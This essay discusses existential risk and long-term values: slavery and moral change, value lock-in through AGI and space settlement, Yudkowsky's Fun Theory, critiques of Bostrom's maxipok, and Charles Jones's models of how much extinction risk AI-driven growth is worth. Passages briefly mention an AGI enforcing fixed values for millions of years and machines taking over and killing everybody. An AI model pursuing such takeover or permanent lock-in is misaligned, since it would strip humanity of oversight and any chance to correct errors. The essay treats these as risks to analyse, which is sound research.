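By the slaveholder's present values, abolition is a disaster, because he will lose his wealth, his rank and what he takes to be the natural order. Judging the future by present values would therefore have ruled out one of the clearest moral improvements in history, and would also rule out any improvement that people today can't appreciate. It also matters whose present values we use, since the people enslaved on his plantation had values too, and we can safely assume that most of them wanted to be free.

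If we judge by the values a planter would hold after reflection, the answer depends on the planter. Thomas Jefferson owned more than 600 people during his life, yet he wrote that he trembled for his country when he reflected that God was just. Abolition would have fulfilled values he already had and mostly failed to act on. But Senator John C. Calhoun had also thought about slavery for years when he defended it in 1837 as "a positive good". He held false beliefs about Black people's abilities, so better information might have changed his mind. Assadi notes that apparent disagreements over values may often be disagreements over facts. Still, a planter who cared nothing for the people he owned could learn every relevant fact and want to keep them enslaved. There may also be several reasonable ways to reflect, which lead to different values.

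If some values hold independently of what anyone thinks, then slavery was wrong in 1830 however content the slaveholders were, and abolition made the world better. Most people today want to be able to say this. But many planters also believed that the truth was on their side, and quoted the Bible to prove it. Even if an independent moral standard exists, people may have no way to find out what it is. *Beyond Existential Risk* observes that a dictator could learn what is morally valuable and not care, or could arrange never to hear an argument that might change his mind.

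Reflection is probably the most usable standard for judging a change in values, as long as the people who are harmed by a practice take part. Planters reasoning among themselves mostly found excuses for slavery, whereas former slaves such as Frederick Douglass told Northern readers what those excuses left out. Abolition came to Virginia through war, against the slaveholders' will, and it was not a catastrophe. We should worry less about resistance to a change than about a change that leaves nobody able to discover it was a mistake, because it has destroyed consciousness, sympathy, or the ability to question what one has been taught.

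### Values that can no longer change

Fixing values for ever would prevent drift but also make every existing error permanent. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable and owed much to particular campaigners, among them the Quaker Benjamin Lay. If somebody had fixed the world's values in 1700, slavery might have lasted as long as civilisation. People today may well hold beliefs that are as bad as the acceptance of slavery and seem just as natural.

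Nobody in 1700 could have done this, because rulers die and their successors change course, as Stalin's and Mao's did, and written instructions lose some of their author's meaning. Assadi explains how artificial general intelligence, or AGI, might remove these obstacles. He defines it as AI that could do almost all human work more cheaply or better than humans. An AGI enforcing a set of rules would not age and could copy itself. Digital error correction could preserve a complicated statement of values, and if a system's goals drifted, its operators might reset it to an earlier state. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman conclude that institutions run by such systems could pursue the same goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. *Beyond Existential Risk* draws on their work and adds that a dominant world power could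 keep backups in many places and check later versions against the originals.

This assumes that engineers will know how to give an AGI stable goals, and perfect copying would preserve any mistake in the original. It also assumes that no rival is strong enough to break the system, which is another reason to share Caplan's worry about a world government.

Settling space could lock in values even if no single power ruled the world. Star systems are so far apart that a defender might hold one against a much richer attacker, for example by putting clouds of dust in the way or threatening to destroy whatever the attacker came for. The first division of space might then last indefinitely, and so might each group's values within its own territory. Assadi hopes this defensive advantage could protect groups from competition, but it would also protect a cruel group from everyone else.

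Someone who holds power for a short time might be able to make it permanent. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a dictator who is secure for only ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and acquires AGI during those twenty. In the paper's judgement, which is not based on measurement, lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. If that is right, preventing extinction is only part of protecting the future.

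Whether to fix values permanently or leave them open to change depends on how good they are now. Suppose, using an invented number, that fixing today's values would produce a future 30 percent as good as the best possible one. Leaving them open has a probability p of eventually leading to a nearly best future, and otherwise drift and competition destroy everything of value. Leaving them open is then better if p is above about 30 percent. Calhoun would presumably have scored his own values at 95 percent and chosen to fix them. Most generations would probably have rated their own values highly, so a high score is weak evidence for fixing them.

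*Beyond Existential Risk* recommends delaying irreversible decisions, for example by making major treaties lapse unless governments renew them and by temporarily banning claims on resources in space. But values cannot stay open to argument for long unless some institution stops the winning side from ending the debate. That institution would have to last, which is a limited form of lock-in, and errors in its design would be hard to correct. A constitution that bans slavery and protects dissent fixes a few things and leaves later generations free to discover what else its drafters got wrong.

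## Is survival enough without fun and a good life?

In this debate, fun means more than pleasure or amusement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a future without human values would be almost worthless, uses the word for nearly everything that makes a life worth living for the person who lives it, which is close to eudaimonia, the ancient Greek word for flourishing. A surgeon at the end of a ten-hour operation may be having fun in this sense, even if her feet hurt. Someone who feels wonderful lying in bed on a perfect drug, but does nothing, is missing most of it. A civilisation could therefore survive for a billion years without pain and still contain very little fun.

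### Fun Theory

In *Fun Theory* (2002), a page on his website, Yudkowsky listed questions such as whether eternal life would be boring and whether people who had outgrown human limits would need artificial danger to enjoy themselves. He later discussed many of them in a series of essays. *31 Laws of Fun* (2009) condenses his answers into advice for novelists who want to imagine a world where people would want to live.

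He had a practical reason for this. *The Uses of Fun Theory* quotes George Orwell's remark that people had come to fear a "rationalised hedonistic society". A reference entry titled *Fun Theory* adds that if nobody can imagine a future worth living in, people may lose the motivation to work towards one. Conservatives also cite the prospect of endless boredom to argue against extending human lifespans.

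Yudkowsky tests a utopia by picturing an ordinary day for someone who has lived there a while. A heaven with golden streets and no work sounds wonderful to an exhausted peasant, but two months later he may be bored. Making a video game easier doesn't always make it better, and Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of life. He would replace drudgery with more rewarding challenges.

A good life also needs novelty, and people who generalise quickly need more of it. Someone who has grasped the pattern behind a hundred puzzles learns little from another one. Becoming more intelligent makes a person bored sooner, but it also lets them work on problems they could not have understood before. Yudkowsky therefore wants people to become more intelligent gradually, fast enough to make sense of their past but not so fast that they can't absorb the change.

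His account of control over one's life is more unusual. In *Free to Optimize* (2009), he imagines a very powerful AI that makes sure you end up with at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750 yourself, so it gives you $250. Although you seem to have earned almost all of the money, you would have ended up with the same amount whatever you did, because the AI would have predicted that too and made up the difference. Suppose instead that the AI gives everyone $1,000,000 without predicting anything. You now finish with $1,999,750. This AI helps you far more but controls your life less, because every dollar you earn makes a difference.

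Yudkowsky admits this is an awkward thing to want, because it depends on how the AI reached its decision as well as on what you received. He proposes giving people a world with better rules that are stable and simple enough to understand, and then leaving them alone. People could learn these rules and build around them, as aeroplane designers do with gravity, rather than pray for exceptions. He would also keep vastly superior minds off the human playing field, because most people dislike being overshadowed.

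These laws rest mainly on what Yudkowsky expects readers to want when they think about it. Many people would swap some challenge for an easier life. A few of the laws also concern what makes a good story. For example, he allows that a real society might abolish pain, but says that fiction cannot. Still, it is hard to deny that someone whose every choice had been made pointless would have lost something, even if he never noticed.

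Fun Theory is also part of Yudkowsky's case for caution. If a good life needs challenge, novelty, friendship, control and many other things at once, a machine with a randomly chosen goal will almost certainly produce a universe without good lives. On this view, extinction is terrible largely because it prevents future fun, so fun is the reason to survive rather than a competing goal. People could still give up too much enjoyment now to protect more of it later, and the argument doesn't establish how much is too much.

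### Purpose when machines do everything better

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel reached a similar list through different reasoning. *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010) proposes joy, growth and choice as broad values for a future that may contain many kinds of mind. Growth here means the appearance of new and richer patterns, such as ideas, art and forms of life, and has little to do with income. Choice means that individuals decide for themselves what to become.

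Survival is not one of the three principles, though all of them require that somebody exist. Growth is a reason to reject permanent stagnation, even in a village where everybody is content, but choice is a reason not to force the villagers to change. If they freely choose to stay as they are, the two principles conflict, and we can't tell from the list alone which should take priority. Goertzel is also more willing than Yudkowsky to let minds very unlike ours carry on these values, so he has less reason to see humanity's replacement as the end of everything good.

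In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks whether people could still have a purpose in a "solved world", in which technology is mature, politics works tolerably well, and machines do every job better than people. Losing paid work is the smaller part of the problem, since people could turn to leisure. But almost all effort would be unnecessary, including the effort people put into leisure for practical reasons. A woman who runs to stay healthy could take a pill instead, and a father who reads to his daughter might know that a machine would choose better books and never lose patience.

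Bostrom answers by listing several goods that could remain. People could feel far more pleasure than they do now, and could take it in things that deserve it, such as beauty or an important truth. They could do things for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes, as a climber does when she refuses to take a helicopter to the summit. Some purposes also depend on who carries them out. If your friend wants you at his wedding, a robot couldn't take your place, even if it were more charming.

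Chess gives this some support. Computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, and millions of people still enjoy the game. But chess players also have jobs, children and friends who rely on them, so their enjoyment can't show how people would feel if nobody relied on them for anything. Someone who values being needed would suffer a real loss in a solved world, but might reasonably accept it in exchange for the end of disease and poverty.

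Humanity doesn't need real danger to give life meaning. A mountaineer risks her own life for a purpose she has chosen, while an extinction risk falls on people who never agreed to it. *31 Laws of Fun* argues that a novelist describing a much better world can't rely on a dark lord about to kill everybody, because part of the task is to show that people in no danger can lead interesting lives. Yudkowsky advises readers who want to confront threats to the whole planet to look for them in the real world today.

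### How much enjoyment must people give up?

For people who count only those now alive, the answer is fairly modest. Let p be the probability that humanity avoids an immediate extinction, Δ the amount by which a sacrifice raises it, and s the fraction of their remaining enjoyment that people give up. The sacrifice is worth making if

(p + Δ) × (1 − s) > p, or s < Δ / (p + Δ).

If p is 80 percent and the sacrifice raises it by one percentage point, s can be at most about 1.2 percent, or roughly twelve minutes of each waking day.

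The amount of enjoyment people should be willing to give up to reduce existential risk rises steeply once future people count. If the risk is 20 percent every century indefinitely, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth about five years of civilisation, so a generation with forty years left should be willing to give up an eighth of its enjoyment. If there is a 5 percent chance of a billion safe years, the same cut is worth about 500,000 years, which is more than the people now alive have to give. Taken literally, the calculation implies that they should give up everything except what they need to keep working.

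People working to reduce existential risk need some fun. In a forum thread called *The right kind of fun?*, one participant reasons that if a person's work does enormous good, the value of her enjoyment in itself is tiny compared with the value of the extra work it motivates. This is a poor reason for her to take evenings off, because if a pill could keep her working without them, by the same reasoning she should take it. It also treats her enjoyment as a way to keep her working, although the work is supposed to protect the enjoyment of people like her.

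A better reason to expect only moderate sacrifices is that most fun hardly competes with safety. Swimming in the sea, for example, doesn't make an engineered virus more likely. Fun and safety do compete for money, but humanity has so far spent very little on reducing existential risk. Ord observed in *The Precipice* that people spend more on ice cream each year than on making sure their technologies do not destroy them. A tax of 1 percent of world output would raise more than a trillion dollars a year. Since people would mostly cut the spending they value least, they would probably lose less than 1 percent of their enjoyment. If the tax lowered the immediate risk of extinction by one percentage point, it would be worth paying even counting only people now alive.

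The calculation is harsher for a single person who wants to do as much good as possible. Suppose again that $250 billion would lower the risk of extinction by one part in 10,000, and that extinction would take forty years of life from each of eight billion people. If she gives the $15 she would have spent at the cinema to reducing that risk, she adds about 17 hours of life in expectation. But if a health charity can save a year of life for $100, the same gift would add nearly 55 days. Anyone who thinks people must always do the most good they can would therefore have to give up their own enjoyment because of poverty and disease, even without existential risk. Most people reject that demand because they think they may keep a large part of their lives for themselves. They can set the same limit on what they do about existential risk and still owe a fair share of the effort.

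A reader of Yudkowsky's essays described a civilisation that can enjoy its resources this year or invest them all and be ten times as happy next year. It faces the same choice every year, so it always does better to wait and never enjoys anything. Growth at that rate can't last in a finite universe, and the risk of catastrophe is a further reason to stop waiting. If that risk is 0.1 percent a year, waiting is no longer worthwhile once it adds less than about 0.1 percent a year to what people can enjoy. Even before then, the civilisation could enjoy part of its resources and invest the rest, as people saving for old age do.

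Waiting longer for technologies that would prolong and improve people's lives is probably the largest sacrifice that safety might require. How much people would lose by waiting depends on how good those later years would be, and models of when to develop such technologies include an explicit weight for that quality.

### Surviving and surviving well

*Beyond Existential Risk*, by William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, separates the quality of the future from the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. It divides the gain from an action into existential impact, which comes from changing that probability (P), and trajectory impact, which comes from changing the expected value of the future if humanity avoids such a catastrophe (K). Fun is part of K. In the paper's example, a strong world government removes a 1 percent risk of extinction from terrorists but lowers K from 100 to 95. Under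 maxipok, the government is the better choice because it raises P, even though expected value falls from 99 to 95.

The result depends on the risk being small. If the terrorists posed a 20 percent risk, the government would raise expected value from 80 to 95. The two options are equal when the risk is 5 percent. People who think the risk of extinction is higher than that can therefore accept the formula and still support a government that restricts some future liberty.

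The formula can also compare the gain from improving the future with the gain from securing it. If the best possible future is worth 100, removing all existential risk would gain (1 − P) × K, while making every surviving future perfect would gain P × (100 − K). The table uses Ord's estimate of a one in six risk over the next century and leaves out later risk.

| Expected quality of a surviving future | Gain from removing all existential risk | Gain from making survival perfect |
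|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 58 |
| 60 | 10 | 33 |
| 90 | 15 | 8 |

Improving the future offers a larger possible gain than ensuring survival when K, the value of the future if we survive, is lower as a share of the best possible value than the probability of survival. Here the two gains are equal when K is about 83. These figures don't account for how hard each gain is to achieve. Nobody knows how to make a future perfect, and a vaccine factory may be much easier to build than a wise civilisation.

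### Are futures either near-worthless or near-best?

A defender of maxipok has to explain why K can hardly change. The assumption that would explain this, which MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy, is that nearly all the probability lies in two clusters of futures, one with little or no value and the other with some very high value, and that nothing people do can move the outcome outside them. Improving a future already in the high cluster would then achieve little.

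The argument works only if the clusters are very tight. Suppose surviving futures are all worth between 98 and 100. Raising the value of a surviving future from 98 to 100 adds almost 2 to expected value, while removing a 1 percent risk of catastrophe adds only about 1. For this reason, the argument also assumes that people can change the probability of catastrophe by a meaningful amount.

One defence of Dichotomy is that any decent civilisation will eventually become nearly ideal. The paper compares this to the way a planet's gravity pulls in whatever comes close enough. Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best path over time, and that one good enough to achieve 1 percent of what is possible, for example, would go on to achieve 90 percent.

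Rich people might bring this about even if they were mostly selfish. Suppose a person's satisfaction is f(x) + g(y), where x is what she spends on herself and y is what she spends on moral causes. Each extra pound she spends on herself adds less satisfaction than the last, while each pound she spends on moral causes adds the same amount. If f(x) = 10√x and g(y) = y/10, she spends the first £2,500 on herself and the rest on moral causes. If she has £1 million, 99.75 percent of it goes to moral causes, although she cares about them only weakly.

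MacAskill and Assadi answer that some selfish desires never level off, such as the wish to live as long as possible or to collect star systems. Moral spending can also go to the wrong things, like endless temples to a favoured god. One critic replies that people who want to do whatever is right, but are unsure what that is, should come to agree as they share their evidence. He concedes that this doesn't work for people with fixed causes. If one person wants to help chickens and another wants to help cows, learning more facts needn't make them agree. People could also agree on something false, and a dictator wouldn't need anyone's agreement.

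Another defence puts an upper bound on value. The paper describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and very happy people, with a restored natural world, little suffering and no war. Few of us would exchange it for a gamble with a 99.9 percent chance of painless extinction and a 0.1 percent chance of something even better. This suggests that such a world already has a large share of all possible value. A bounded theory adds up everyone's wellbeing, then applies a function that flattens towards a ceiling. The paper gives tanh as an example of such a function. If the ceiling is 100, a total wellbeing of 3 units has a value of 99.5, and a hundred times as much wellbeing adds only half a point.

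For survival to be enough, the ceiling on value has to be low enough that most surviving futures come near it, but high enough that the present world doesn't. If the present world were already near the ceiling, survival could add little more value. If the universe contains an enormous number of aliens, anything people do changes the total value only slightly. Even a flattening curve is almost straight over such a small range, so someone who accepts a ceiling should often act as if there were none.

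A common-sense utopia ten times as large doesn't seem ten times as good. The deeper problem is that suffering doesn't seem to have a similar limit. If the whole solar system were going to support beings in agony, we might face a gamble that would either end this future painlessly before it began or make it ten times larger. If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, the gamble is worth taking only when the chance of the painless end is above 90 percent. (The paper gives the condition as a chance below 10 percent, which appears to swap the two outcomes.)

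If there is a low limit to how good the future can be but no limit to how bad, a hell that filled the roughly 10²² star systems within reach could outweigh the best possible future by at least that factor. Any probability of such a hell greater than one in 10²² would then make human survival bad in expectation, so this defence of maxipok could end up recommending extinction.

The critic who compared helping chickens with helping cows also doubts that the future will contain many lives not worth living, because people could choose to die. He makes an exception for suffering that someone creates as a threat. This view is too hopeful, because farm animals can't choose to die and the owner of a digital mind might not let it switch itself off.

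The remaining defence is that the best use of resources is vastly better than almost any other. Suppose some material, which MacAskill and Assadi call "valorium", yields more value per unit of energy than anything else. If typical uses yield less than a thousandth as much, a future without valorium is nearly worthless, however pleasant it looks. This resembles Yudkowsky's view that a small error in values could ruin everything. The paper replies that most possible arrangements of matter are worthless, but people don't arrange matter at random. General Motors, for example, reliably makes cars even though most ways of putting metal together don't produce one.

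Evidence from human experience is mixed on how much better the best possible experiences could be than those people have now, and MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as the next. But perceived brightness and loudness rise much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and there are some signs that pleasure does too. MacAskill and Assadi also propose a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of your life, and three days of the best possible experience followed by almost ten years of neutral existence. Three days is about 1/1,200 of ten years, so preferring the ten good years implies that the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as the best you have had. People who choose the ten years may be unable to imagine that experience, though, since no human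 brain has felt what a differently designed mind might feel.

Even if valorium exists, different groups may divide the universe between them. If those who produce it control 30 percent of the resources, the future could be about 30 percent as good as possible, which falls between the two clusters. The same critic objects that with a vast number of groups the average would be stable and hard to influence, so the main task would be to avoid extinction before the division. This is right if the groups choose their values independently. But they would all descend from one civilisation, and most of them might inherit a cruel habit from it.

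Uncertainty weakens Dichotomy further. Someone who thinks it has an even chance of being true also has to plan for the possibility that it is false. If she ignored that possibility because the stakes would be far higher if Dichotomy were true, the same reasoning would require her to give even more weight to theories on which the best things are billions of times better than ordinary ones, however unlikely those theories are. Her choices would then depend on whichever theory put the highest value on the best things.

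### Does maxipok still work as a rule of thumb?

A defender of maxipok can give up Dichotomy and say that only catastrophes have lasting effects, because everything else fades over millions of years. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that lock-in could make lesser choices last as long, and that the claim wouldn't support maxipok even if it were true. If only the end of civilisation has lasting effects, altruists should protect civilisation of any kind, including one run by machines that had killed everybody. Preventing such a takeover, which Ord ranked as the most urgent task, would no longer be a priority.

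One participant in an online discussion of the paper objected that it attacked too strong a version of Bostrom's maxipok rule. Bostrom called maxipok at best a rule of thumb. The participant argued that one case of bad advice doesn't refute a rule of thumb, which should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other simple rules. He had argued elsewhere that other rules might do better than maxipok, but he thought the paper showed only that good exceptions exist, without giving people a practical way to find them.

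He also argued that most kinds of lock-in that could predictably damage the future would leave it with less than a tenth of its potential value. Such lock-in counts as an existential catastrophe, so altruists following maxipok would already try to prevent it. In the formula, the damage is counted under P instead of K. This reply is good where it applies, as it clearly does to a permanent cruel dictatorship. It doesn't cover a world government that reduces the future's value by 5 percent, and the participant accepted that an even division of space between a good civilisation and a useless one would also be an exception.

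The reply also makes much depend on where the threshold for catastrophe is set. Suppose it is 10 percent of the best possible value. Moving a future from 9 to 11 percent would then count as averting an existential catastrophe, while moving it from 11 to 90 percent would have no value under maxipok, although it does almost forty times as much good. Maxipok can still be useful if few realistic choices involve the middle of the range. Nobody has good evidence on how the possible kinds of lock-in are distributed, so it is hard to say how often the rule would mislead.

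MacAskill and Assadi recommend that altruists instead work on "grand challenges", events where people's decisions could change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1 percent. Besides extinction risks, these could include decisions about the rights of digital minds and who owns resources in space. One reader of *Against Maxipok*, a summary published by the research organisation Forethought, complains that people don't even know how to reduce existential risk, since some claim that slowing AI down makes the world safer and others claim that pressing ahead does. The complaint applies at least as strongly to grand challenges, because someone who wants to improve the values of a distant civilisation has to predict which values will spread and judge which are best.

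Survival is also easier to cooperate on. Another participant noted that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on whose values or procedures should shape the future. Countries that disagree about what makes life worth living could still agree to ban engineered plagues, since that requires little more than a shared wish to stay alive.

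## How much extinction risk is economic growth worth?

In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that societies should put sustained economic growth ahead of almost every other aim, because growth compounds. He points out that if the American economy had grown one percentage point more slowly each year between 1870 and 1990, Americans in 1990 would have been no richer than Mexicans. If two equally rich countries grow at 3 percent and 2 percent a year, the first will be 2.7 times as rich as the second after a century and seven times as rich after two. A permanent one-off rise of 10 percent in everyone's income would do more good at first, but the extra percentage point of growth would overtake it within ten years.

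Cowen counts leisure, work that people do at home, and the pleasures of an unspoiled environment as part of growth, along with measured output. He gives later generations' wellbeing as much weight as our own. He sets two constraints on pursuing growth. Societies must respect human rights, which he treats as nearly absolute, and the growth must last, so he also cares about the environment and the stability of civilisation. A technology that enriched everyone for fifty years and then killed them would violate the second constraint. But that constraint gives no guidance on a technology that would probably enrich everyone and has a 1 percent chance of killing them.

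Growth also can't compound forever. In *This Can't Go On* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, calculated the effect of 2 percent annual growth over another 8,200 years, less time than has passed since people began farming. Output would grow to about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its current size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's world economy.

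If output has a ceiling, faster growth mainly means reaching it sooner. Output would multiply as much in about 5,500 years at 3 percent a year as in 8,200 years at 2 percent. If humanity then had a billion good years ahead of it, arriving 2,700 years early would justify an extinction risk of at most about one in 370,000, by the reasoning Bostrom used about delays in settling space. Faster growth matters much more if humanity will last only a few centuries, because it would then improve most of that time.

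### Money and years of life

Economists compare income with survival by looking at what people pay for safety. Suppose that 10,000 workers each want an extra $1,000 to take a job with an additional one-in-10,000 chance of death. Together they receive $10 million, and the added risk kills one of them on average. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. It measures how people trade money against small risks, not what they would accept in exchange for certain death. American government agencies use figures of around $10 million or more.

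How much people gain from growth depends on diminishing marginal utility, which means that each extra dollar benefits a person less than the one before. Economists often measure how fast this happens with the coefficient of relative risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, known as logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, whether from $20,000 a year to $40,000 or from $1 million to $2 million. At a coefficient of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last. The coefficient also measures caution. A person offered a coin toss that would permanently double or halve their consumption would be indifferent at a coefficient of 1 and would refuse at 2.

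Charles I. Jones, a Stanford economist who studies growth, has used these ideas to ask when invention becomes too dangerous. In *Life and Growth* (2010), he compares invention to Russian roulette. Nearly all new ideas make people richer, but there is a tiny chance that one will kill a huge number of people. In his simplest model, each generation chooses a growth rate much as a driver chooses a speed, and faster growth means a higher death rate.

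If the coefficient is below 1, people should keep their economy growing at a steady pace, however rich they already are. Where the danger is extinction, they get steadily richer until extinction occurs. If the coefficient is 1 or more, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer, and eventually they do better to stop growing the economy and enjoy what they have. Jones gives the example of someone who already eats sushi for lunch, dinner and a midnight snack, for whom another day of life is worth more than having sushi for breakfast too.

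In a fuller model, scientists can also work on ideas that save lives. Concern for safety might then slow growth from 4 percent a year to 1 percent, but would not stop it. The published version, *Life and Growth* (2016), keeps the general conclusion that the best growth rate may be far below the fastest possible.

### How long to run a dangerous technology

Jones later applied this approach to artificial intelligence in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper that a journal published as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). He asks how long people should run an AI that speeds up growth while it is running but might kill everyone.

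Let g be the yearly growth rate while the AI runs, δ the yearly probability of extinction and T the number of years. Set today's consumption at 1. People survive with probability e^(−δT), and if they do, they consume c = e^(gT) every year from then on. To keep the problem simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. People should therefore choose T to make

e^(−δT) × u(c)

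as large as possible, where u(c) is the utility of a year at consumption c, and being dead has a utility of zero.

Running the AI for a little longer raises consumption by a proportion g, which adds g × c × u′(c) to utility, where u′(c) is the value of one more unit of consumption. It also brings a probability δ of losing everything, at a cost of δ × u(c). People should stop when the two are equal, which happens when

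u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For the United States, Jones divides $10 million by forty remaining years to get $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. Population size and the discount rate cancel out because the gains and losses fall on the same people at the same time.

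Take growth of 10 percent a year and an extinction risk of 1 percent a year. People should run the AI until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption. With logarithmic utility, u(c) is a constant plus the natural logarithm of c, and c × u′(c) is 1, so the value of a year of life is simply u(c). It is 6 today, when c is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the constant must be 6. The stopping point is then

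6 + ln c = 10, so ln c = 4 and c = e⁴, or about 55.

If consumption (c) grows 10 percent a year, ln c reaches 4 after 40 years. With a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, the chance of surviving that long is e^(−0.4), or 67 percent. People with logarithmic utility should therefore accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer.

At a coefficient of 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, which also makes a year of life worth six years of consumption today. At consumption c, a year of life is worth 7c − 1 years of consumption. This value reaches 10 when c is 11/7, so people should stop once consumption has risen by only 57 percent. The table gives Jones's results for a yearly risk of 1 percent.

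| Coefficient of risk aversion | Years of use | Consumption multiplies by | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 54.6 | 33 percent |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4 percent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2 percent |

At a yearly risk of 2 percent, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so in all three cases people should never switch the AI on. Jones says both risk figures are "completely made up", and he chose them to show how much the answer depends on them.

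Even the gamble with a one-in-three chance of extinction raises expected utility only from 6 to 6.7 (0.67 × 10). With logarithmic utility, people accept a higher total risk from a technology that is safer per year, because they use it for much longer. At a yearly risk of 0.5 percent, they would use it for 140 years and face a 50 percent chance of extinction. As the yearly risk approaches zero, the total risk approaches 63 percent. With a relative risk aversion coefficient of 2, the total never exceeds about 5.4 percent.

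The refusal at 2 percent is also sensitive to the figure used for average consumption. In a later paper, Jones puts average American consumption at $56,000, which makes a year of life valued at $250,000 worth about 4.5 years of consumption instead of 6. With that ratio, people with logarithmic utility should run the AI for about five years at a yearly risk of 2 percent, accepting a total risk of about 10 percent.

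### Rich people, poor people and the shape of the curve

On this model, poorer people should be more willing to accept extinction risk. At a coefficient of 2, someone who lives on half of average American consumption values a year of life at only 2.5 years of her own consumption. She should accept even the 2 percent yearly risk for about five years, until her consumption has risen by 71 percent, whereas the average American should refuse it from the start. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, Jones also suggested that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

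The choice between a coefficient of 1 and 2 matters more than almost anything else in the model. Jones points to a large economic literature that uses values above 1. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York questioned this in his *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (the slides are dated 2023 but discuss Jones's work from 2025). In Jones's model, a 1 percent rise in consumption raises the value of a statistical life by a percentage equal to the coefficient plus about one sixth. The studies Lashkari cites find an increase of only 0.5 to 1 percent, which implies a coefficient of roughly 0.3 to 0.8. With a coefficient that low, utility has no ceiling, and people should accept nearly any risk for enough growth.

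This is a serious problem for Jones's cautious results, but those studies compare people within today's range of incomes. They provide little evidence about how much a fifty-fold increase would be worth to someone who is already comfortable. A person may greatly value moving from a bad flat to a good house but have little use for many more houses.

### Why infinite wealth may be worth little risk

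Jones's other model drops the assumption that all the growth comes at once. Without the AI, consumption still grows at 2 percent a year. Adopting it brings a one-time risk of extinction at the start, followed by permanently faster growth if humanity survives. Jones looks for the highest risk at which adopting the AI is still worthwhile.

The coefficient-of-2 case is easy to work through. Utility is again 7 − 1/c. Jones discounts the future at 1 percent a year, net of births, and deaths take away another 1 percent, so later utility shrinks at 2 percent a year in total. Adding up utility over all future years gives

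- 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325 without the AI,
- 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 341.7 with growth of 10 percent a year,
- 7/0.02 = 350 with infinite consumption from the first day.

The cut-off for 10 percent growth is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent. The cut-off for infinite consumption, which some economists call a singularity, is 1 − 325/350, or 7.1 percent.

Infinite wealth adds so little because utility has a ceiling of 7 and people are already at 6. Each further doubling of consumption adds half as much utility as the last, so the gains (½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on) never total more than 1. If consumption would otherwise stay where it is, infinite wealth would be worth an extinction risk of up to one in seven. But ordinary growth would deliver half of that gain anyway, which lowers the cut-off to one in fourteen.

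Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so it implies that infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and treats it as a reason to prefer risk-aversion coefficients above 1. His reason is more a judgement about the conclusion than evidence about how people feel, though most readers will probably agree with him.

As the economist Philip Trammell has pointed out, a fixed ceiling oddly implies that an infinitely rich person a thousand years ago would have reached it, even though they could not have bought antibiotics or a telephone. If new products raise the ceiling, growth from invention may be worth more than the model implies.

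### Longer lives change the answer

An AI that could raise growth to 10 percent a year might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones considers what happens if it halves the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Later utility then shrinks at 1.5 percent a year instead of 2, and the total becomes

7/0.015 − 1/0.115 = 458.

Halving mortality raises the cut-off from 4.9 percent to 1 − 325/458, or 29 percent, because it adds about 116 units, seven times as much as raising growth from 2 to 10 percent. The table shows the cut-offs for other cases.

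| Coefficient | 10 percent growth | Infinite consumption | 10 percent growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

In Jones's model, extra consumption soon adds almost nothing to well-being, but each extra year of life is worth as much as the one before. Jones says that mortality and existential risk are "in the same units". Someone who could die of cancer or in an AI catastrophe cares about the total chance of dying, and will accept more of one risk for a large enough cut in the other. People who are already well off therefore have a much stronger reason to accept existential risk for better health than for more wealth.

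### Caring about the far future

Jones finds that people who give future generations full weight would refuse such gambles if the AI brings only wealth. As the discount rate, net of births and deaths, falls towards zero, so does the cut-off, because extinction would destroy an unlimited future and even infinite consumption has limited value.

The working paper gives the opposite result if the AI also halves mortality. At a coefficient of 2, when Jones lowered the discount rate net of births from 1 percent to −0.45 percent, the extinction-risk cut-off for infinite consumption rose from 30 percent to 91 percent. Giving future generations more weight increases the loss from extinction, but it also increases the gain from better health, because they would live longer too.

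Part of that 91 percent comes from population growth. Jones kept the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate meant that the population would grow faster forever. He also worked out a case without this effect, in which the same number of people are born each year and nobody discounts the future. Doubling their lifespans doubles the number of people alive at any time, which justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

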